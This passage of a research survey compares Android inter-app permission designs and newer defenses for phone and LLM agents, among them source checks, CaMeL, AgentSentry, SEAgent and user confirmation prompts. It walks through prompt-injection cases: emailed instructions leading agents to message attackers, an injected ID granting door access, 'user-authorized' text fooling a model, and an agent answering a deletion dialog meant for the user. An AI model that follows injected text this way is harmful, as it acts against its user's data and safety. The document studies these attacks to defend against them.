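The reductions build up along a chain of messages. Suppose a game messages a photo app, which then messages a texting app. The texting app keeps only the permissions that all three hold, so it can send a text only if the game and the photo app also have permission to send texts.

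With only these rules, any app could stop another from working properly by sending it a message. Felt and colleagues therefore had Android start a separate copy of the receiving app whenever a message would reduce its permissions. The copy the user is working in keeps its full permissions. Some apps, such as a music player, can only run as a single copy, so each message reduces that copy's permissions until the app closes. Apps can protect themselves by refusing messages from senders that lack certain permissions.

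Replies do not reduce an app's permissions. In one of the paper's examples, Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that served a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to identify the bottle, then sent the result and the user's location to its server. The scanner had no permission to use the location, so if its reply had counted as a message, Beer Cloud would have lost that permission just when it needed it. Felt and colleagues accepted that a malicious reply could still mislead the app that requested it, but thought such attacks would be uncommon.

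Their prototype, built on Android 2.2, blocked all the attacks they had found in the core apps. But some honest apps would have needed extra permissions. Beer Cloud would have needed permission to use the camera just to call the scanner. ScrobbleDroid, which posted the songs a user had played to a website, would have needed four more permissions to connect to the music player, though the player did not use all four for that job. Of 20 apps chosen at random, 11 deliberately offered services to other apps or used such services, so their developers might have had to make small changes.

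Felt and colleagues suggested that Android could spare apps these extra permissions by asking the user to approve a particular pair of apps for a particular action, but they did not build that prompt. They also gave no timings for Android. Each extra copy of an app on Android uses memory and battery power, but they expected that usually only one copy would be open at a time.

IPC Inspection does not stop an app from passing on data it already has.

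### Passing along the names of the callers

*Quire*, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, also from 2011, left more of the decision to the apps. In its version of Android, a request carries a list of the apps that led to it. Suppose a hostile app without location permission requests the user's location from a mapping app, which then requests it from Android's location service. The service receives both apps' names and refuses because the hostile app lacks permission.

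Under IPC Inspection, the mapping app cannot prevent this. Under Quire, it can leave the first app's name off the list and make the request on its own authority. This is useful when an app should share only a harmless part of what it can do, such as giving the name of the city but not the exact position. The default is safe because an app passes the whole list along unless its developer chooses otherwise. An app gains nothing by adding false names to the list, because an extra name can only lead to a refusal.

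Keeping the list added about 70 microseconds to a call between two apps, a 21% slowdown for a call that did nothing else. A chain of ten apps added only about a millisecond. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the design with a payment app and an advertising service, but they did not count how many known attacks it would stop. In their prototype, developers had to mark the functions that should receive the list and rebuild their apps. The design does not protect against two apps that cooperate on purpose, since either can drop the other's name from the list.

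*Scippa* (Backes, Bugiel and Gerling, 2014) moved this record-keeping into Android's kernel, the core of the system, so developers no longer had to pass the list along. The paper also explained why an Android app often couldn't tell who had sent it an Intent. Android delivers Intents through a system service, so the recipient's direct caller is that service, not the original sender. The recipient then often passes the message to another part of its own program, and even the direct caller's identity is lost in that step.

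In Android 4.2.2, any app could still switch Wi-Fi and GPS on or off through one of Android's own apps, a flaw Felt and colleagues had found in version 2.2. Backes and colleagues suspect it survived because the component couldn't identify the sender of a request, and adding a new permission for every component of this kind would have been too inflexible.

Scippa gives the recipient the chain of senders and also shows the original sender which apps received its message, which could expose Intent hijacking. It slowed the kernel's handling of messages by 2.23% and complete exchanges between test apps by 3.7% to 25.3%, depending on message size. In tests modeled on known attacks, the receiving components could always identify the app that had started the chain. A hostile app can hide the apps that called it but cannot hide itself, and Scippa loses the chain if an app passes work between its own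 threads in certain ways. Scippa only supplies information, so each app still has to decide which senders to trust.

### One policy for the whole phone

*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that takes the decision away from apps and checks messages, shared files and local network connections against a central policy. One rule forbids an app that can read contacts from communicating with one that can use the internet. Another prevents an app without permission to keep the phone awake from making Desk Clock sound an alarm. Because the apps don't make the decision, the policy can also stop two apps that are cooperating.

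The researchers wrote rules against attacks from four earlier papers, rebuilt those attacks, and found that the system detected all of them. This is good evidence that the enforcement worked, but not that the policy would catch an attack nobody had written a rule for. Twenty-five students then used 50 popular apps on the system, and it wrongly blocked no exchanges, though the researchers had expected some false alarms. On average, a new decision took 6.2 milliseconds, a remembered one took 0.4, and checking an Intent took 8.6, which are delays too short for users to notice.

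There were probably no false alarms largely because of how apps behaved at the time. Most of the 50 worked alone, and those that did contact other apps usually just opened them or shared something with them. An explicit exception let one app open another if the message carried no data. An OS-level assistant's job, by contrast, is to carry data between apps, so a rule that blocked communication between apps with private data and apps with internet access would stop it from doing much.

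Android did not adopt any of these designs in full, and compatibility is a likely reason. Bugiel and colleagues warned that apps would probably crash under IPC Inspection, because developers assumed that an app would keep any permission it was granted. Giving those apps more permissions would stop the crashes but undo some of the protection. Quire relied on work from developers, who had little reason to do it, as Felt and colleagues had argued. Bugiel and colleagues' system needed someone to write and maintain a policy for every app in the store, or at least for every combination of permissions that mattered. Google has instead made narrower changes, such as Android 16's protection against Intent redirection.

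### The noodle recipe under the old rule

None of these researchers had assistants in mind, but it is possible to work out what IPC Inspection would do to one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the user grants a separate permission for each action in the noodle recipe example:

- The assistant holds {read email, edit list, send messages}.
- The email app holds {read email}.
- Lisa holds { }, the empty set, because she has no app on the phone.

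The assistant calls the email app, which returns Lisa's email. The original rule exempts replies, which kept Beer Cloud working, so receiving the email doesn't change the assistant's permissions. If Lisa's email contains an instruction to send a message, the assistant still has permission to send it.

The obvious remedy is to count replies as well. The system then has to choose whose permissions to compare with the assistant's:

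| Version of the rule | What the assistant keeps after reading the email | Adding noodles to the list | Sending the message Lisa's text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies don't count (the original) | Read email, edit list, send messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Replies count, and the email app is the source | Read email | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replies count, and Lisa is the source | Nothing | Blocked | Blocked |

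Both stricter versions block the message, but they also block the shopping list. The user asked for the list but not the message, and the calculation doesn't take that into account. Because Lisa has no permissions, keeping only the permissions she shares leaves the assistant with none, so a single email from a stranger would block every action that needs a permission. If the assistant ran as a single copy, like the music player, those actions would stay blocked until the assistant restarted.

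Quire would let the assistant avoid this problem by dropping Lisa's name and adding the noodles on its own authority. But something has to decide when that is appropriate. If the language model that has just read Lisa's email decides, her text can influence the decision.

### A source check for AppFunctions

Ahn and Lee tested a rule much like the stricter versions in the table. Their modified Android records which apps' screens an agent has read in the last 60 seconds. When the agent calls an AppFunction that changes something, such as one that sends a message, Android withholds the call if any app in the record is missing from a list of trusted apps, unless the user has confirmed the action. Android also withholds the call if the record is empty. It never blocks functions that only read data.

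The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, which were easy to fool. Both chose the attacker's recipient every time, so the check was all that stood in the way. These are the results when Android built the record itself and nobody confirmed anything:

| Situation | Trials | Calls withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the attacker, after reading an untrusted app | 19 | 19 |
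| Harmless message, after reading the same untrusted app | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless task, after reading only a trusted app | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless task that needed another app's content | 3 | 3 |
| Unrelated harmless task, started soon afterwards | 1 | 1 |

The check stopped every attack, but it also stopped every harmless message that followed the same reading. In the last row, a record from one task carried over into the next because the 60 seconds had not run out. These numbers are too small to estimate a false alarm rate, but the false alarms clearly come from the design, because the rule depends on what the agent has recently read, not on what it put into the message.

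In another version of the test, the same check stopped all ten attacks and let all ten harmless messages through, but the test program had marked the harmless messages in advance as confirmed by the user. The result shows that a confirmation can override the rule, but not whether the rule can recognize a harmless message without one.

One clear advantage of the check over warning the model is that it doesn't depend on how an injected instruction is worded. When Ahn and Lee labeled the untrusted text for Qwen2.5-7B, the model ignored a blunt injected instruction in all ten trials. When they rephrased the instruction in four ways, two versions succeeded in all ten trials, and the other two succeeded in three and five. Text that claimed to be "user-authorized" still worked on the model every time, but Android withheld the message each time.

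Blocking by source would affect many ordinary requests, because users often ask an assistant to look up details they don't know. Ahn and Lee examined sensitive details, such as recipients and account numbers, in the correct solutions to AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. In 44 of 81 cases (54%), the detail appeared in the agent's surroundings, such as a calendar or a document, but not in the user's request. In one task, the user wanted to invite "the same participants" as in an earlier meeting, and only the calendar listed their names. With a narrower definition of a sensitive detail, the share was 25 of 57 (44%). These counts come from matching text, which does not prove where an agent would get a detail, and most of the sources may well be trustworthy.

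### Web pages inside a trusted app

A record of apps can also be so coarse that the system trusts too much. If the user's browser is on the trusted list, the system trusts everything the browser displays, including an advertisement from a stranger.

Browsers distinguish between these sources by giving each document an origin, which combines the protocol, host name and port number of its address. Ahn and Lee built a page that contained a second document from a different origin and read both through Android's accessibility interface, which many phone agents use to read the screen. The data identified the app that displayed the text but included no origin for either document. The result was the same on an unmodified copy of Android 16 with Google's web component.

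An agent that reads the screen this way can tell when text is in an embedded frame, so it could refuse to act on all such text. But it can't accept frames from one site and reject frames from another, because it doesn't receive the frame's origin. Ahn and Lee tested only two versions of the component and do not rule out other ways of getting the origin. They don't call the omission a vulnerability, because Android never promised to provide the origin.

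They then modified a browser to supply the missing origins and tested a more precise rule, which let the agent share a selected passage only if it came from an approved origin. When both documents contained identical text, the rule allowed the approved copy and blocked the other. Comparing the text alone could not have distinguished them. The system also stored the passage when it was selected, so that a page could not change the words before the agent sent them.

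This rule avoided the crude blocking caused by the 60-second record, but the test was narrow. The researchers ran each condition once and simulated the user's approval. They also called the functions directly, because their live agent never chose the disallowed passage in 24 trials. Another app might also be able to pose as the browser and supply false origins, since the prototype does not verify who sends them.

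### Planning before reading

Other designs for AI agents try to limit what a stranger's text can affect. FIDES, as Ahn and Lee describe it, labels the data an agent handles and enforces rules about where it may go. CaMeL goes further by dividing the work between two language models. One reads only the user's request and plans which tools to use and in what order. The other processes outside text, such as an email, but can't change the plan.

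In the noodle recipe example, the planning model would write a plan to search the email, extract the ingredients and add them to the list. The other model would read Lisa's email and return the ingredients. If the email also contained an instruction to message someone, the assistant would not do so, because sending a message is not in the plan. It would still add the ingredients to the list, so CaMeL avoids the worst of the old rule's over-blocking.

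The outside text can still supply the details of an action. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL with an agent that controlled a smart home. The owner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access.

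CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, and a rule about who may supply an ID for the front door could in principle have prevented this. But someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, as with Bugiel and colleagues' policy for the phone.

### Permissions for a single task

AgentSentry bases an agent's permissions on the user's request instead of the source of the text. In *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that permissions should belong to a task and not to the agent. When the user makes a request, AgentSentry identifies the type of task and creates temporary permissions from a template. It blocks everything those permissions don't explicitly allow and withdraws them when the task ends.

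The researchers demonstrated AgentSentry on an Android emulator. A user asked an agent to register for an app, which meant finding a verification code in an email. The email also contained an instruction to forward private information to an attacker. Without AgentSentry, the agent followed the instruction. AgentSentry let the agent read emails from the app's domain but not send any, so it completed the registration and leaked nothing.

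This is the only test in the three-page paper, which gives no rates for attacks stopped or tasks completed. Still, the idea fits the noodle recipe well, because a temporary permission to search email and edit one list would cover the task without letting the assistant send messages. It also removes the carryover that Ahn and Lee found, since nothing remains after the task.

Vaguer requests would be harder to handle. If the user says "deal with Lisa's email", AgentSentry can't determine which permissions the task needs until something has read the email, so it would have to grant broad permissions or stop the agent partway through.

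### Labels on tools and sources

Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent to consider both the source of the text and the seriousness of the action. It labels each tool by whether the tool reads or changes something, how sensitive the action is, and whether the results are private or come from an unverified source. As the agent works, SEAgent graphs how information moves between the user, the agent and the tools. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

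One of its rules blocks an action of moderate or high sensitivity if information from an unverified outside source could have reached it. If the email search counts as such a source, the rule would probably block sending a message. It would not block adding noodles to a list if that action is labeled low sensitivity.

SEAgent clears its graph and the agent's working context after each request. Otherwise, a web search could make a later, unrelated request for a photo look suspicious, much as the old record did in Ahn and Lee's test. If a new request needs something from an earlier one, SEAgent retrieves that item and restores its place in the graph, which preserves the record of where it came from.

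In the researchers' tests, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, which completed as many tasks as an agent without protection and raised few false alarms in most situations. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps tools apart, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases that needed several tools.

These are the best combined results among the designs described here, but they don't establish how well SEAgent would work on a phone. Ji and colleagues measured protection on two sets of tasks and usefulness on two others. The rules may have caused little trouble partly because the usefulness tasks seldom required a sensitive action based on a stranger's text. An assistant that reads and answers Lisa's email would regularly need to take such actions, and the rule as written would block its replies.

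The labels could also be wrong. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trustworthy supplier, and they had a language model assign the labels, which people then checked. On a phone, the tools come from thousands of app developers, whose descriptions can be wrong, as Shi and colleagues found with MCP tools. A label based on a wrong description could understate how dangerous a tool is.

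### Whether labels avoid the over-blocking

Labels avoid some of this problem. A label that stays with Lisa's email doesn't have to affect the assistant's next task, and a rule can treat a shopping list differently from a bank transfer. IPC Inspection only compared sets of permissions, so it couldn't do either for an assistant that had read her email.

Tracking a label through a language model is harder. TaintDroid could follow a phone number as an app copied it from one variable to another, but a language model processes the request and the email together, and any word it writes might depend on either. Giving everything the model writes afterwards the same label as Lisa's email is cautious, but it brings back much of the old over-blocking. Felt and colleagues rejected this kind of tracking for apps in 2011 for a similar reason. They expected that following indirect influence as well as direct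 copying would label far too much and slow programs down more than tenfold.

CaMeL avoids the problem by making the plan before any part of the system reads the email. This probably makes it less flexible, because the planner can't read the email and so can't plan a next step that depends on what Lisa wrote.

The following table applies the newer designs to the noodle recipe. The entries are inferences from how each design works, not test results, and they assume the user confirms nothing.

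| Design | Ingredients from the recipe | An extra item Lisa slipped in | A message Lisa's text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Lee's 60-second record, email app not trusted | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same record, email app trusted | Added | Added | Sent |
| CaMeL, with no special rule for list items | Added | Added | Blocked |
| AgentSentry | Added | Added | Blocked |
| SEAgent, with list changes labeled as low sensitivity | Added | Added | Blocked |

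The last three designs can distinguish the errand from an unrelated action, which the intersection rule couldn't do. But none of the five designs in the table can distinguish the ingredients from the extra item, because both come from the same email, go to the same list and need the same permission. The extra item here, a carton of butter, does little harm, but the attacker who got an ID for the front door used the same weakness.

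For details that matter more, Ahn and Lee suggest checking separately whether the information comes from an acceptable source and whether the user authorized this particular action. A payment app could then accept an account number from the user's contacts but not from an email, and still refuse a payment the user hadn't asked for. To check the source, the app would have to receive a record of it along with the number. In Google's shopping-list sample, the app receives only plain text.

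Even the modified browser kept a passage linked to its source only when the agent shared it word for word. An assistant usually summarizes, translates or picks out the parts it needs, which makes the link much harder to maintain. In those cases, Ahn and Lee propose treating the source as unknown and either withholding the action or asking the user to approve it again.

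## Does asking the user to confirm prevent misuse?

Asking the user prevents some misuse, but people approve most of the requests their phones show them, including many they did not expect. Several defenses against injected instructions, including SEAgent and Ahn and Lee's check, rely partly on asking the user. Studies of app permissions are the best available guide to how well that might work, although their results may not apply to assistants.

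### Permission lists at installation

Until Android 6.0, users saw a list of an app's permissions just before installing it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people used this list. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The laboratory result was nearly the same, even though people tend to exaggerate their caution. Of 24 participants, four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know about it.

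Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half the answers included at least one correct option.

Some of the confusion probably came from the layout. Android put each permission under a broad heading in much larger type. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Only 35% of people knew it let an app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

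The warnings helped a minority of users. A fifth of the 25 laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions, and six had learned about permissions from reviews. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few attentive users could protect the rest by writing such reviews. That would not work for an assistant's confirmations, because nobody else can judge whether a user wants to send a particular message.

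### What apps did after the user had agreed

Even users who read the list couldn't tell when an app would use its permissions. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for permission-protected resources, and 75% of these came when the user had no sign that the app was running. The screen was off for 60% of all requests.

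Afterwards, the researchers showed the participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Thirty of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one. Together, they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), most often because the request seemed irrelevant to what the app did. The researchers chose the screenshots to cover many apps and permissions, so the 35% does not apply to all 27 million requests.

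Asking the user every time was infeasible because apps obtained location data, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues pointed out a different weakness in asking only the first time, just as Android was about to adopt that approach. A user may reasonably let an app use their location while they are looking at a map, without expecting it to continue when the phone is in their pocket.

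### Prompts at the time of use

Since Android 6.0, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while they are running, as iOS apps already did. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded how 1,719 people in ten countries and territories responded to these requests on their own phones over 30 days. They made about 36,000 decisions and refused 16.7% of the requests.

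Participants refused 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not, which suggests that people use what they know about an app when they decide. They still granted 73% of the unexpected requests, but this is not an error rate, because many of those requests were probably legitimate. The researchers asked about expectations after each decision, so participants who had just refused a request may have been more inclined to call it unexpected.

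Participants also refused fewer requests when the app gave an explanation (7.1%) than when it didn't (15.4%). Cao and colleagues did not judge whether the explanations were true, and they cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 apps in which many explanations were wrong. If a false explanation works as well as a true one, an attacker can use it to get approval.

The study provides less evidence about habituation, the tendency to stop reading warnings after seeing too many. An earlier American study had found a refusal rate of 16%, so there is no sign that people in general became more careless in the three years between the studies. Neither figure shows whether a given person refuses less often after hundreds of prompts. The most direct evidence of habituation in these studies comes from the 2011 laboratory sessions, where three participants volunteered that they had stopped looking at permissions.

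Participants also said they would have preferred to make 24% of the permissions they granted temporary. Android 10 let users limit location access to when they were using the app, and participants with that version chose this option for two thirds of the location permissions they granted. Android 11 added one-time access to location, the microphone and the camera.

### Treating the user's own action as consent

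A prompt interrupts people, often to ask about something they have just tried to do. Someone who taps a camera button has already shown that they want to take a picture. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the system treat the tap itself as permission.

In this design, the camera button inside an app belongs to the operating system. The app decides where to put the button but can't draw over it or press it. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't place it under a finger that is already moving. The system also checks that the tap came from a physical device such as the touchscreen. The app can then take a picture, but it gets no permanent access to the camera.

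The researchers supported the design with several kinds of evidence:

- **Expectations.** In a survey of 186 people, most believed that an app could not use the camera or send text messages until they pressed the relevant button. Most thought an app could use their location without such a press, but that it should not be able to. In fact, Android apps with the permissions could use all three at any time.
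- **Existing apps.** In 100 popular Android apps, 62% of the 143 uses of sensitive resources followed directly from something the user did. Only five apps truly needed permanent access.
- **Known flaws.** The design would have prevented 36 of 44 access-control flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.

This shows that the approach suits most apps and largely matches what people think apps should be allowed to do. The researchers did not test whether people make fewer mistakes with it. They acknowledge that an app could trick users into tapping a real button, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

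System pickers apply a similar principle to stored data. Android 13 introduced a photo picker that gives an app only the pictures the user selects. Developers did not widely adopt it at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google is pushing more Android apps to use the new photo picker*. Google Play now restricts broad access to photos and videos to apps that need it, such as galleries (Google, 2025). Developers thus had little reason to use the picker until Google pushed them, much as with verified links.

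The contact picker in Android 17 goes further by letting an app request only the phone numbers of the people the user selects, and by making that access temporary (Walker, *Contact Picker*, 2026). Android 17 also opens this picker for some older apps that use the previous method. Apple has let users choose individual contacts since iOS 18 (Malwarebytes, *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts*, 2026).

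No known study has measured how much these pickers reduce the data apps collect. The pickers limit what an app receives by design, but they don't limit what the app does with it afterward. Walker advises developers to save the selected data immediately because their access will expire, so an app may keep its copy long after its access ends.

Confirmation relies on a tap showing what a person wanted, which it no longer does when an assistant can operate the screen. The file-deletion dialog in Qian and colleagues' tests was supposed to get a person's consent, but the agent answered it. Roesner's system would reject such a tap because it didn't come from the touchscreen. It is unclear whether Android's pickers and dialogs distinguish a person's taps from Gemini's when Gemini is operating an app.

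### When Gemini and Siri AI ask

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes two kinds of check when Gemini operates an app through the screen. Gemini may pause and have the user take over for steps such as entering a password or payment details, signing in, creating an account and completing a transaction. For other steps, such as sending a message to a driver or changing a delivery address, it "aims to" ask for confirmation and then performs the step itself.

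Handing control to the user is a stronger check than asking for confirmation, because a user who is asked to confirm may see only Gemini's description of what it is about to do. After a handover, the user finishes the order on the food app's own screen, which would normally show the items, the address and the price, and presses the app's own button. This is close to user-driven access control, and it is what happened when Gemini left Siddiqui to pay for his meal.

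Google does not promise that either check will always work. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google says that Gemini is designed to require confirmation before purchases, but on the help page it warns that Gemini might buy something without permission and that an injected instruction could make it place an order without asking. If an injected instruction can do that, whether Gemini asks presumably depends at least partly on the model that has read the instruction.

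According to the help page, monitoring the task is the most important protection, and users are responsible for Gemini's mistakes. Users can watch its progress live and stop it at any time. But Gemini works in the background so that they can do something else, and watching every step of an order could take as much of their attention as placing it themselves.

Apple's system uses "dynamic risk evaluation" to decide when to ask the user to confirm an action, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on Apple's developer forum. Developers can add their own confirmations and require the user to unlock the phone first. Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, citing an Apple presentation, reports that actions following one of Apple's schemas automatically receive a risk label based on their effects. Siri is more likely to ask before actions that delete something,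 send data out or change shared content, and declining blocks the action.

This relies less on developers, who have often overlooked optional protections. But the labels come from the schemas, and the preview Apple announced in November lets Siri AI use custom actions that fit no schema. It is unclear how Siri will rate the risk of these actions, or whether a developer's description could make a dangerous one look harmless.

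### When an approved action does more than the user approved

A confirmation can describe an action correctly and still omit some of its effects. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in coding agents, which ask for approval before running commands on a programmer's computer. In one example, the approval named a command that installs the packages a software project needs. The installation also ran a script and wrote a file, but the approval didn't mention any file changes.

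The researchers compared 111 approvals with what happened afterwards. They sorted effects into six broad classes, such as running a program, changing a file or using the network, and counted the approvals that missed at least one class. They then checked how many gaps remained if the approval also drew on information available beforehand:

| Information used | Approvals with a missing effect, of 111 | Of these, in 11 runs on real projects |
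|---|---|---|
| Only what the approval stated | 40 | 10 |
| General knowledge of what the command does | 17 | 2 |
| The project's own configuration files as well | 13 | 0 |

Most of these effects were ordinary. A programmer who installs packages usually expects new files, so 40 of 111 is not the rate of dangerous approvals. But an attacker who can change a project's files could hide a harmful effect behind the same harmless-looking command.

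Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any automatic rule can do with incomplete approvals. Suppose two requests look identical, but only one should be approved. A rule based only on the request must treat both alike. If it approves with probability p, it handles the first correctly with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so it can't be certain of handling both correctly. A person who sees only the same text presumably faces the same limit.

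Predicting a command's effects before approval left fewer of them undisclosed but led to more approval requests. The researchers had a program make the predictions from the project's files. In 17 test runs on projects new to the program, undisclosed effects fell from 10 to 3. A cautious policy based on the predictions required an additional approval in 17 of 18 cases, including eight of the nine chosen as harmless or low-risk comparisons. In nine of the runs where the policy required this extra approval, nothing happened beyond what the simpler approval already covered. No users took part, so the study does not show how people would have responded.

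Similar gaps are likely on phones. In Nassi and colleagues' test, opening a Zoom meeting was enough to stream video of the user. With the mislabeled PDF tool that Shi and colleagues found, a user who approved "convert this PDF" would have unknowingly approved an upload.

### How often an assistant can afford to ask

The case for confirmation is strongest when an action can't be undone. Often only the user knows whether they wanted the action. None of the designs that restrict an assistant by source or task could distinguish Lisa's ingredients from the butter she slipped in, but the user probably could at a glance. Purchases are also infrequent, and people already have reason to check what they are paying for.

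Asking the user to confirm doesn't reliably prevent misuse, though. People grant most of the requests that surprise them, and SafeBreach's attack made Gemini treat a "yes" to a harmless question as consent to something else. Confirmation may be the last check before a payment or message goes out, but the system needs other limits in case that check fails, such as permissions that cover only the current task.

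The opposing view is that confirmation will fail as agents ask more often. The permission studies support this only indirectly, because Android's prompts are fairly rare. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study each made about 21 permission decisions in a month. An assistant that confirmed every message and calendar change could exceed that in a day. A rule based on sources, such as Ahn and Lee's, would also require frequent confirmation.

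Gemini Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, lets users approve a list of tasks one by one or press "Confirm all", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Approving everything at once is convenient when the list is harmless, but it can also approve a harmful task along with the rest.

An assistant should probably ask for confirmation rarely. It could add items to a shopping list without asking, because the user can easily remove them, and ask only before making payments, messaging new recipients or deleting anything permanently. The drawback is that some unwanted but reversible actions will go ahead.

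### What the user needs to see

For an approval to mean anything, the prompt has to show what the assistant will do, who will receive the result, what data it will use and where the important details came from. Each of these would have exposed, or could expose, a different failure:

| What the prompt shows | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Action | The user thinks they are answering a harmless question, as in SafeBreach's attack |
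| Recipient | A merchant's payouts go to an attacker's account, as in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration |
| Data | Siri adds a detail from a private conversation to a group invitation |
| Source | The user lets in a stranger whose ID came from an altered message, as in Ji and colleagues' test |

The confirmation prompt should describe the specific action. "Send your address to a new number, taken from Lisa's email" tells the user what they are approving, while "Allow Gemini to send a message?" is too broad, like Android's permission headings. The system should take the recipient and data directly from the pending request, because a summary written by the assistant could repeat whatever misled it.

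The approval must also apply only to the request on the screen. On Samsung's Epic 4G, nothing tied the factory reset to the user's confirmation. An assistant could have a similar flaw if an earlier "yes" remained valid after the recipient or amount changed.

The source is the hardest of the four to show, because the system may lose track of it once the assistant has summarized a text or combined it with others. In that case, the prompt should list the source as unknown, because a guess could make a stranger's account number look as if it came from the user's contacts.
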